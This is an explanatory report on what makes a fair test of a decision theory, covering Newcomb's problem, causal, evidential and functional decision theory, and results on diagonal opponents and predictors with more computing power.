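# Fair and unfair tests of a decision theory when the opponent has more computing power

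## What is a fair test of a decision theory?

A decision theory is a rule that picks an act, given an agent's beliefs, preferences and options. Philosophers and computer scientists test these rules with thought experiments simple enough to work out what an agent following the rule would do and what rewards it would get. Many feature a powerful being, usually called Omega, who predicts or simulates the agent and sets the rewards accordingly. When a theory does badly against Omega, its defenders often answer that the test was unfair. Researchers disagree about what makes a test fair, especially when Omega has more computing power than the agent.

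### Expected value, and two ways to calculate it

The orthodox rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value by the agent's own lights. To find the expected value of an act A, the agent lists the states S that the world might be in, multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of that state if the agent does A, and adds up the results:

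EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The formula corrects this mistake by using a different probability of passing for each act.

Much of the disagreement in the field is over the word "if" in that formula. The probability of a state if the agent does A can mean its probability given the evidence that the agent does A, or the probability it would have as an effect of the agent's doing A. The two readings agree for the student, but they differ for someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it does not cause the next toss to land that way. Evidential decision theory (EDT)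 uses the evidential reading and picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the causal reading and picks the act whose effects are best in expectation.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky 2008), the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy. Omega sets down two boxes in front of a person and flies away. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). Omega has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing, and its predictions have been right on all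 100 observed occasions.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Omega has already left, so the agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. Omega foresees this reasoning, so the agent typically gets $1,000.

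An EDT agent takes one box because doing so is strong evidence that the box contains $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT) form a newer family, the logical decision theories. According to the reference page *Newcomb's Problem*, an agent following any of them decides as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. An agent that reasons this way treats the prediction as depending on its own conclusion, so it takes one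 box.

So EDT and the logical theories agree about Newcomb's problem, though for different reasons, but they disagree about a second case. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An EDT agent gives up smoking, since smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion and because the lesion, unlike Omega's prediction, does not depend on a model of the agent's decision.

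### Testing by verdict and testing by earnings

A thought experiment can count against a theory in two ways. The older way is to provide a counterexample. In the lesion case, for example, nearly everyone judges that the agent should smoke, which counts against a theory that forbids smoking. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) takes this approach. Because philosophers are divided over Newcomb's problem, the paper uses other cases, where intuitions agree more closely, to decide between the theories.

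The other method measures how well the agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares score a theory by the average utility its followers would get if they faced the same dilemma repeatedly. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky more bluntly proposes finding the agents who leave with the most money and working out from them what a reasonable decision is.

Not everyone accepts earnings as evidence for or against a decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they hold before choosing. He argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, though he grants that most of those who choose rationally will leave with $1,000 while almost all of the others will leave with a million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT usually make a similar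 argument, that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case in which irrationality is rewarded. Someone who holds this view can dismiss a poor score. Anyone who does count earnings has to say which problems count, because without some restriction any theory can be made to fail.

### Why no theory wins on every problem

Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a deliberately silly rule, which tells an agent to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent that follows the rule does poorly on most problems. But it would beat followers of CDT, EDT and FDT if Omega could tell how agents decide, gave a fortune to those who choose alphabetically and penalised everyone else. A clever agent could not collect the prize by noticing that the alphabetically first option pays and choosing it for that reason. In the 2008 essay's version, where the rule is to take the alphabetically last option, a person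 who picks that option for another reason gets nothing.

The recipe is general. Take any theory X, however good, and imagine an Omega who pays $1,000,000 to every agent except followers of X. A follower of X gets nothing whatever it does, and the most foolish of its rivals gets a million. Since X could be any theory, no theory can earn the most on every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this for their own theory. They hold only that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT on "fair problems", by which they informally mean problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. (A problem in which the payoff depends only on what an agent does or would do, and not on how it came to do it, is called decision-determined.)

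That qualification about the dilemma at hand matters. In the forum thread *Omega gives you a choice of either $1 or $X*, one participant argued that no theory can be best even if Omega never looks at anyone's source code. Suppose some theory were at least as good as every other on all fair problems, and call an agent built on it BestDecisionAgent. Omega watches each agent take a separate test, then offers it a choice between $1 and a larger sum. The larger sum is $2 if the agent acted in the test as BestDecisionAgent would have, and $100 if it acted differently. BestDecisionAgent leaves with $2 and some other agent leaves with $100, so BestDecisionAgent's theory is not the best.

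Another participant replied that the rival gets its $100 by failing at some other game. An agent might still do best over a lifetime of the problems it is likely to meet, even if it loses a few of them. Yudkowsky and Soares would not need this reply, because they exclude problems like this one, where Omega pays for behaviour in a different problem. I find their exclusion reasonable as far as it goes, but a variant in the same thread seems to get around it.

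In this variant Omega simulates BestDecisionAgent facing the same choice, and sets the larger sum at $100 if the simulated agent takes the $1, and at $2 if it does not. If BestDecisionAgent always takes the larger sum, nobody can get more than $2. It does better by randomising, and the participant who worked through the numbers found that BestDecisionAgent's earnings peak at about $26, when it takes the $1 with probability 97/196, just under one half. But a rival that always takes the larger sum expects about $50.50 against that same simulation, even though Omega ignores the rival's algorithm and its conduct elsewhere.

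### Two complaints in one word

People who call a test unfair may be making either of two complaints. One is that Omega rewards or punishes agents for the algorithm they use to choose. The alphabetical Omega is a clear example, because two agents take the same option and only one of them gets the money.

The other complaint is that the opponent has an advantage the agent cannot match. It may have information the agent lacks, or it may move after the agent has committed itself. It may also have more computing power, so that it can simulate the agent from start to finish while the agent cannot do the same. An opponent could have these advantages over every agent while treating them all by the same rule, without prejudice against any theory. This report deals with this complaint, chiefly as it concerns computing power.

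A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two complaints are connected. They imagine someone who owns a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anybody who takes the same action as the copy. The rule applies to everyone and appears to concern only actions. Yet Fiona always loses, because she always does what her copy does, while Carl (who follows CDT) and Eve (who follows EDT) might win. The owner doesn't need to know which theory a player follows, only to be able to run Fiona's algorithm. An opponent with enough computing power to do that can therefore single out one kind of agent under a rule that mentions only what agents do.

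Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's result in a corresponding game, where the goal is to avoid copying Carl. They admit that they do not know how to find the corresponding game in general, or whether one always exists.

### Unfair, impossible and merely hard

Losing does not show that a problem is unfair, since an agent can also lose because nobody could have won or because winning was difficult. If Omega pays only agents who choose alphabetically, the problem is unfair. If a perfect predictor kills a traveller in whichever city the traveller chooses, survival is impossible. If Omega offers anyone $1,000,000 for the prime factors of a very long number, the problem is fair but hard.

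An impossible problem can still reveal a difference between theories. The traveller's case is known as Death in Damascus, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's version survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. Death has predicted the choice perfectly and will be waiting in whichever city the traveller chooses. Fiona accepts that she will die, stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. Whichever city Carl expects to choose, he has reason to choose the other. Under a procedure that the philosopher James Joyce proposed for such cases, Carl settles on fleeing with probability 49.95%, which costs him about $500 on average, and he still dies. Failing to survive counts against neither theory, but the wasted money may well count against Carl's.

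Whether a problem is impossible also depends on the agent's resources. Death can foresee any pseudorandom choice, but a traveller with a truly random coin would have an even chance of escape. Computing power matters in the same way. The factoring problem has the same terms for everyone, but once Omega sets a deadline, it is hard for an agent with a fast enough computer and impossible for an agent with a slow one, even if both follow the same decision theory.

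## Is Newcomb's problem already unfair?

Newcomb's problem also offers everyone the same terms, and Omega only needs to predict people well. Defenders of CDT have nonetheless complained since the 1970s that the game is rigged against them. If they are right, a predictor can be unfair merely by predicting well, even if it has no more computing power than the agent.

### A reward for irrationality

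One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) gave what became the standard answer. It grants that EDT agents tend to leave the experiment as millionaires and CDT agents do not, though both would like to. But if someone predicts behaviour well and pays generously for irrational behaviour, irrational people will get rich. On this view, the money shows what Omega chooses to reward and doesn't show which choice was sensible.

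Gibbard and Harper supported the answer with a second version of the experiment, in which the subject opens the opaque box first and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. They imagined a million subjects, of whom 10,000 found a million dollars, and only 100 of those 10,000 also took the thousand. A person who already holds the million gains by taking another $1,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking it. If getting rich showed that a choice was rational, it would be rational to leave the thousand, since nearly everyone who got rich did so, and they thought that conclusion absurd.

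Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, quotes both passages to answer them, and he accepts the conclusion presented in them as absurd. He argues that any agent that could bind itself in advance would resolve to leave the thousand, so a theory whose followers never wish they had a different theory must also tell them to leave it. Both EDT and CDT fail this test. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise denies that EDT agents' winnings in Newcomb's problem vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalize.

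David Lewis, another defender of CDT, looked for a case that would turn the taunt against EDT, one in which EDT agents can see that the choice they reject has already earned a rich reward. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, concluded that no such case is possible. Suppose a predictor convincingly announces that he has put a million aside for whoever makes the choice that EDT forbids. The announcement makes that choice good news, so EDT now recommends it, which contradicts the assumption that EDT forbids it. CDT agents, by contrast, can be certain that one-boxers will find a full box and still see no reason to one-box.

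### Two comparisons of the winnings

Suppose that 100 people take one box and 100 take both, and that the predictor is right about 99 people in each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people, $1,000,000 each | 1 person, $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 person, $1,001,000 | 99 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The last column has the familiar averages, with one-boxers ahead by $979,000. But in each of the other columns, where the content of the box is the same for everyone, a two-boxer gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer. These figures are consistent because 99% of one-boxers found a full box, compared with 1% of two-boxers. That difference is worth $980,000 on average to the one-boxers, and taking only one box costs them $1,000.

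The averages are how much money we should expect someone to have once we learn which choice she made. The comparison within a column measures how much a particular person would have gained by choosing differently while her box stayed as it was. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer defends the second comparison and concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have.

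Neither comparison can settle the dispute on its own. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the average return on an act, given that someone performs it, is the act's value according to EDT, so assuming that rational people maximise this return amounts to assuming that EDT is correct. Likewise, holding the content of the box fixed assumes CDT, because that is how CDT evaluates an act. *Richness and rationality* defends the view that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved. The underlying disagreement is about whether a full box is part of the agent's luck, like good weather, or part of what she achieves by deciding as she does.

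### Did the two groups have the same opportunities?

Wells holds that one-boxers end up richer by luck. His argument begins with a game he calls Bluecomb, which has the same two boxes as Newcomb's problem but replaces the predictor with an observer, who fills the opaque box for players who seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month, takes one box and makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and makes $1,000. Blue is far richer, but only because Blue's eye color brings better opportunities. Blue leaves $1,000 behind each month by taking only one box. Green could not have done any better, because Green's opaque box was empty.

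Suppose Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with some neural property that one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack. Wells argues that this property works like blue eyes, because people with it get a chance at the million much more often than people without it. Comparing the earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is then no better a test of their reasoning than comparing Blue's earnings with Green's.

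The analogy is weaker than it looks. Green could take one box every month forever and still find it empty, whereas a two-boxer who became a settled one-boxer would start to find full boxes unless the predictor stopped being reliable. EDT doesn't recommend Blue's behaviour either. As Wells notes, players who know their own eye colour learn nothing about the box from their choice, so EDT tells them to take both, and Bluecomb therefore gives no rich EDT agents to explain away.

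Wells thinks earnings can reveal rationality when opportunities are equal, and he designed a game to show it. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, taking it for free earns $1,000 and paying for it loses $2,000. After the coin toss, a perfect predictor foresees whether the player will pay and sets a light accordingly.

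| | Predictor expects the player to take the box for free | Predictor expects the player to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | A second coin decides |
| Invoice in the box | A second coin decides | Light off |

The player may look at the light for free before choosing, or may spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it. An EDT agent who sees the light on reasons that paying $3,000 for the box would prove that it holds the cheque, for a sure net gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying means an average loss of about $3,667, and taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. So she pays whatever she sees. She can foresee this and would rather avoid it, so she spends $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes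 the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

A fair coin toss determined the box's contents before the predictor did anything, so worse opportunities can't explain the EDT agent's losses. She would avoid these losses if she could commit in advance to taking the box for free, but Wells replies that the CDT agent can't commit in advance either and still does better.

A reply to Wells, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that he has described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. It derives four possible problems from his example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them. It also gives a separate case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up poorer. But it concedes that EDT agents typically have better opportunities to make money in the four problems, which is a large part of what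 Wells alleged about Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim about opportunities more directly. He starts with a type of example familiar from debates about free will. Jones votes by pressing one of two buttons, M or O. A chip in his brain can detect a pattern of activity that always precedes a choice to press M, but sometimes occurs without one. If the chip detects the pattern, a man named Black takes control and makes Jones choose O. Jones in fact chooses O by himself, and Black does nothing. Many philosophers would still say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for M's candidate.

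Ahmed then alters the example until it becomes a version of Newcomb's problem:

1. Black stops interfering with Jones's choice. If the chip detects the pattern, he reprograms the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for O's candidate. Jones can now press M, but he still can't vote for M's candidate.
2. The machine pays out money instead of recording votes. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses.

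Jones presses O and receives $1,000. He had an opportunity to press M, since nobody was controlling his choice. He had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, for the same reason that he had no opportunity to vote for M's candidate in the original case. It follows that he had an opportunity to get the million, although a two-boxer would say that he never had a chance at it.

This is the best reply to Wells, because it accepts the idea of an opportunity and uses it against him, but it has two limits. Ahmed presents the conclusion as conditional, so anyone who thinks that Jones did have an opportunity to vote for M's candidate can reject it. The argument also assumes that the chip never misses a person who is about to press M. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, 1% of one-boxers get nothing, so a person can take one box without getting the million.

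### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky addresses the charge by asking which facts about an agent may affect its payoff. He calls the procedure that works out each agent's payoff the mechanism of the problem. A problem is action-determined if its mechanism depends on nothing about the agent except the actions the agent has already taken. It is decision-determined if its mechanism depends on nothing about the agent except what sort of choice the agent makes, at a decision the agent actually faces in the problem. A decision-determined problem can involve chance. For example, Omega might fill the box for one-boxers with a probability of 90%, which gives every one-boxer the same odds.

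| Problem | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|
| One button pays $1,000 and another pays $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor equally reliable about everyone | No | Yes |
| Omega pays only those who choose alphabetically | No | No |
| A hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer | No | No |

By this standard, the lesion case is an odd test for defenders of the logical theories to use against EDT. Smokers with the lesion run a different risk from smokers without it, so the payoff doesn't depend on the decision alone.

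CDT agents do as well as anyone on action-determined problems. Newcomb's problem is outside that class, because Omega acts on a choice that the agent has yet to make. Yudkowsky sees the appeal of holding people responsible only for what they have already done, but he argues that the wider class that includes Newcomb's problem is no less impartial, because all agents who make the same decision face the same prospects, whatever algorithm they used. The mechanism also uses no more information about the agents than an action-determined one would, since it depends only on choices they actually make.

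He contrasts this with an Omega who pays everyone except the followers of one theory. Those followers could fairly complain, since no choice of theirs could earn the money. But a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem would have found a full box if she had been the kind of person who takes only one. The philosopher James Joyce, defending CDT in a 1999 book, imagines a two-boxer named Rachel who admits she wishes she were the type who leaves the $1,000. She says she envies one-boxers their options but doesn't approve of their choice. Yudkowsky replies that the only thing she wants to change about her type is the decision it makes. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he holds that people shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone they envy only for their choice.

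Yudkowsky constructs an agent named Gloria to show what an agent needs to do well on the wider class of problems. She knows the expected payoff of each kind of decision and makes the one with the highest. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and no other agent can systematically beat her on decision-determined problems. She also does well in Wells's game with the light. A coin has determined what is in the box, and paying for it wastes $3,000 whatever the light shows, so she looks and takes it for free, as the CDT agent does.

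Gloria's success can't prove that decision-determined problems are the fair ones, because Yudkowsky built her to win on them. It is equally true that nobody beats a CDT agent on action-determined problems. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to prefer the wider, decision-determined class, and he offers two. The first is that a CDT agent who expects to face such problems and can change how she decides would choose to decide as Gloria does, because she sees that changing before Omega makes its prediction would cause Omega to fill the box.

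His second reason comes from a case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's car has broken down in the desert, and he promises to reward a passing driver for taking him home. Once he is home, paying will gain him nothing. If the driver can tell that he won't pay, she leaves him there. In Yudkowsky's version, the trip costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100. A selfish driver who is a good judge of character will rescue only those who will pay, because she wants to make $80 and has no interest in rewarding irrationality.

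People do read one another's faces, and Yudkowsky argues that if they can do so even slightly, a problem is no longer action-determined. A CDT agent might keep her promise to the driver in order to protect her reputation, but that helps only when the driver judges her by her past actions. Yudkowsky answers the complaint that such dealings are unfair by asking, "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?"

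Yudkowsky and Soares later restated the defence in terms of what agents can control. They hold that it is unfair to punish agents for their decision procedure, since an agent may have no say in which procedure it runs, but that it would be odd to claim agents have no say in what they do. They also object to using the claim that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality as an independent argument for taking both boxes, because whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute.

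The contrast between procedure and action is less secure than Yudkowsky and Soares make it sound. A deterministic agent's procedure and situation determine what it does, so a critic may ask how an agent that can't control its procedure can control its action. They answer that CDT faces the same difficulty, since it also tells a deterministic agent to compare several acts when it can perform only one. That puts the two theories in the same position, but it doesn't make the distinction between fair and unfair rewards any more secure.

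They acknowledge that they can't yet draw that line exactly. They say that some theory may match or beat all its rivals on fair problems "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized", and they list a simple formal criterion among the things they would still like to have. Without one, their report that they know of no fair problem on which FDT loses is hard to test, because a critic who finds a problem where FDT loses has no agreed way to show that the problem is fair.

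### Can a predictor respond only to the act?

When Omega fills the boxes, the act it is supposed to respond to has not yet happened. Omega has to examine something that already exists, such as the agent's brain, program or past behaviour. Everything therefore depends on whether the details of the algorithm affect the prediction in any way other than through the act. For the problem to be decision-determined, the following must hold for every algorithm that leads to a given act:

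P(Omega predicts one-boxing, given the act and the algorithm) = P(Omega predicts one-boxing, given the act)

A perfect predictor meets this condition however it works, since its prediction always matches the act, but a predictor that makes mistakes might not. In a footnote to his original paper, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects someone to decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky observes that this version is not decision-determined, because a person who takes one box after a coin toss does worse than one who does so after thinking. He removes the difficulty by assuming that the predictor is equally reliable whatever algorithm an agent uses.

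Without that assumption, people who perform the same act can expect very different sums. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the one-boxers who decide quickly, but only 40% of those who decide by a calculation too long for it to follow. The quick one-boxers average $990,000 and the slow ones $400,000. Two-boxers whom the predictor gets right only half the time average $501,000, more than the slow one-boxers. In general, if the predictor is right with probability r₁ about a given one-boxer and r₂ about a given two-boxer, the one-boxer can expect more only if r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1.001.

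This predictor pays slow thinkers less, even though it doesn't intend to penalize them. The claim that it cares only about the act is therefore true of its intentions, but its payments also depend on how fast the agent thinks.

Yudkowsky recognises that the driver's judgement in Parfit's case depends on more than what the hitchhiker will do, since some people blush more easily than others and some sincerely but wrongly believe that they will pay. He says that such a case has "decision-contamination" and is not strictly decision-determined, and that Gloria's method doesn't apply to it. This leaves a gap between his two main arguments, because his definition of impartial treatment covers ideal predictors, but his appeal to real life concerns drivers who don't meet that definition.

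The gap matters less when the differences between algorithms are small. If the predictor's accuracy is between 98.5% and 99.5% for everyone, any two one-boxers' average winnings differ by at most $10,000, while one-boxers average over $960,000 more than two-boxers. Calling that game rigged against an algorithm would be perverse. This defence weakens as the errors grow and depend more on how people think, and it fails altogether for the slow one-boxers above.

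### What a real predictor would need

Neal (2026), a statistician, argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Newcomb's problem could actually arise, contrary to the common view. EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal thinks a predictor could beat that figure for human subjects with present-day methods, by using statistical patterns in people's backgrounds and in the results of an examination.

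Neal sets out thirteen conditions. The predictor must be part of the physical world and must not see the future. It must fill the boxes before the participants deliberate, and they must then have ample time, with pen and paper, to change their minds. The experimenters must not exclude everyone inclined to think carefully. The predictor must be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, although Neal says he assumes this mainly for simplicity.

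One of the conditions closely resembles Yudkowsky's assumption of equal reliability. It requires that, once a participant takes her choice into account, her estimate of the predictor's accuracy doesn't depend on anything else she knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going. For a realistic experiment, Neal allows the accuracy to vary within a narrow band.

A predictor that relies on background facts can meet this condition only while the participants lack some of the information behind its predictions. Suppose it relies heavily on whether people have studied decision theory. Two one-boxers with different educations then have different chances of finding a full box, so the problem is not decision-determined. If a participant knows how the predictor uses her education, she is like a Bluecomb player who knows the colour of her eyes, and she learns little more about the box from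 her choice. Neal argues that it is rational to take both boxes with this kind of predictor.

His analysis supports the charge against such predictors. They reward people for traits that happen to go with one-boxing, and a poor result is little evidence of how well someone chose. There is no obvious reason why the logical theories would imply otherwise. A predictor that uses only school records doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so it is more like the lesion than like Omega, and an FDT agent should take both boxes too.

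Neal's view of nearly perfect predictors weakens the charge. He argues that predicting people this accurately would require simulating their thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may always be. If a simulated person is conscious, as a functionalist about the mind would hold, a participant can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be full or empty. CDT then recommends taking one box, and its followers get the million. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either, and counts the original's money as her own. Taking one box then has a causal expected gain over taking both of 0.5 × $1,000,000 minus 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. Any probability of being the simulation above about 0.1% would be enough to favor one box. Neal adds that if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, the participant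 may do best to choose at random.

The argument is less persuasive for agents that are computer programs, which Neal excludes from the standard problem. Someone can prove what a short program will do without running it, so the program would have no reason to suspect that it was inside a simulation. CDT would then tell it to take both boxes, and its followers would still be poor. (Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant in which the agent can compute the prediction, uses a predictor that reasons about the agent in this general way.)

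Parfit's driver follows part of the stranded man's reasoning and guesses the rest, so she responds both to his decision and to how easy he is to read. She therefore fits neither of Neal's descriptions. She may treat two equally honest men differently if she can follow more of one man's reasoning than the other's before she has to drive on.

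## Can an opponent with more computing power defeat any agent?

Parfit's driver has to guess part of the stranded man's reasoning because she doesn't have time to follow all of it, but with a fast enough computer she could. In Newcomb's problem, Omega uses that kind of foresight to pay people for making one particular choice, while a hostile opponent could use it to ensure that whatever an agent chooses is the wrong choice.

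### Losing ten rounds out of ten

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of a guessing game. In each round the opponent secretly writes down a bit (0 or 1), the agent guesses, and the opponent shows the bit. A correct guess wins the agent $1 and a wrong guess costs it $1. The agent is a computer program that makes no random choices, and the opponent has a copy of it. Before writing anything down, the opponent takes three steps:

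1. It gives the copy all the bits shown so far.
2. It runs the copy until the copy produces a guess.
3. It writes down the other bit.

The agent then makes the same guess as its copy and loses. After ten rounds it has lost $10. An opponent that works out what the agent will do and arranges for that to fail is called a diagonal opponent. The name comes from Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which constructs a number that differs from every number on a list.

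Take an agent that guesses 1 if the last two bits were both 1, and otherwise guesses 0. The game goes like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's guess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opponent's bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On these bits, a player who always said 1 would have been right seven times and won $4, while one who always said 0 would have lost $4. On any sequence of bits, one of these players wins whatever the other loses, so at least one of them doesn't lose money. The agent, however sophisticated, therefore finishes at least $10 behind a player who always gives the same answer.

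The comparison makes the simple players look better than they are, because the opponent chose its bits to beat the agent. Against the program that always says 1, it would have written down ten zeros. The agent's loss is therefore no evidence that always saying 1 is a better way to guess. The game has the same fault as the one in which Fiona must avoid matching her own copy. But it does show that for every agent that doesn't randomise, some opponent can beat it in every round.

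### How much more computing does the opponent need?

If the opponent has the agent's program, it needs very little more. The computer scientist Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved this in 2006 for programs that predict infinite sequences of bits. He measured the complexity K of a predictor or a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For every computable predictor p there is a computable sequence s that p gets wrong at every step, and

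K(s) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is a constant that is the same for all predictors. The program that generates s only has to run p and reverse its answer, and the instructions for doing that are short. Legg points out that the argument also works for measures of complexity that include time or memory, because reversing one bit costs almost nothing.

In Legg's terms, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. A predictor only slightly more complex than that can do this by running all the programs up to n bits long and copying one whose output fits the bits so far. Its designer has to build in the number of these programs that produce bits forever, so that it can determine when to stop waiting for the others.

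The sequence that defeats the predictor p is computable, so a slightly more complex predictor can get every bit of it right. That predictor fails on some other sequence, and so on without end.

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard turned this into a contest between two programs. A predictor tries to guess an evader's next bit, and the evader tries to produce a bit the predictor won't guess. Each has access to the other's past moves but not its code. Hibbard proved that, for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that learns to beat every evader that runs within the limit, and an evader that learns to beat every predictor that runs within it. Each may lose early rounds, but from some point on it wins them all.

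Hibbard's predictor works by exhaustive search. After n rounds, it runs every evader program up to n bits long and discards those whose output doesn't match the real evader's moves. It then copies the next move of the first remaining program. A wrong program can cause mistakes only until its output differs from the real evader's. Only finitely many programs come before the right one in the list, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

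This search is far beyond any real computer. Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. There are about 5 × 10¹²⁰ possible programs of up to 400 bits, so after 400 rounds the predictor would have more programs to run than the universe has performed operations. An opponent with the agent's source code only has to run that one program, so access to the code can matter much more than speed. Against a simple agent, though, a smaller search might be enough.

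Hibbard also ran software experiments with more modest programs, which used lookup tables to learn patterns in their opponent's choices. Both sides usually started with tables of equal size. A side's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them. When the programs made random choices more often, the contest was stable and neither side could take everything.

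Hibbard reads these results as evidence that prediction contests are an unstable race for computing resources. The results are weak evidence for contests in general, because his rules gave a larger table to whoever had just won, which would tend to turn a small lead into a large one. The effect of the random choices is more informative. A lookup table can't learn to predict a random number generator, so neither side could exploit those moves, however large its table.

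### Three games with an ideal predictor

Even unlimited computing power may not protect an agent from defeat. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that no computer could carry out in full. It considers every program that might be generating the bits, gives more weight to shorter programs, and drops those that the evidence rules out. In 2011, participants in an online discussion asked whether a human could ever beat a predictor using this method, and the answer depended on how the game was scored.

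| Game | What each player does in a round | How far a computable rival can get ahead of the ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic scoring | States a probability for the next bit, and adds to its score the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that appears | By a fixed amount at most |
| Betting | Stakes part of its money on 0 or 1 at even odds | By a fixed multiple at most |
| Forced guessing | Calls out 0 or 1, and wins or loses $1 | Without limit |

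The limit under logarithmic scoring has a short proof. The ideal predictor's probabilities are in effect a weighted average of the probabilities that all its computable rivals would state. If a rival has weight w in that average, the probability M that the ideal predictor gives to a whole sequence x is at least w times the rival's probability P:

M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

A player's total score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the ideal predictor never falls more than log(1/w) behind this rival, however long the game lasts. For a rival with a weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 points in base 2. In the betting game, the ideal predictor always has at least 1/1,024 of that rival's money. The proof holds for any sequence of bits, including one chosen by a diagonal opponent.

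The forced guessing game is the ten-round example played forever. Its opponent must be even more powerful than the ideal predictor, since it has to work out what that predictor will guess. The ideal predictor loses $1 in every round. At any point, either the player who always says 0 or the player who always says 1 has lost nothing overall.

Against this opponent, the ideal predictor soon puts the probability that each bit is a 1 close to 50%, which is sensible. Suppose it puts that probability at 50.01% and the next bit is a 0. Under logarithmic scoring, it does only about 0.0003 points worse in that round than a predictor that said exactly 50%. Under forced guessing, the same slight preference makes it guess 1 and lose the full dollar.

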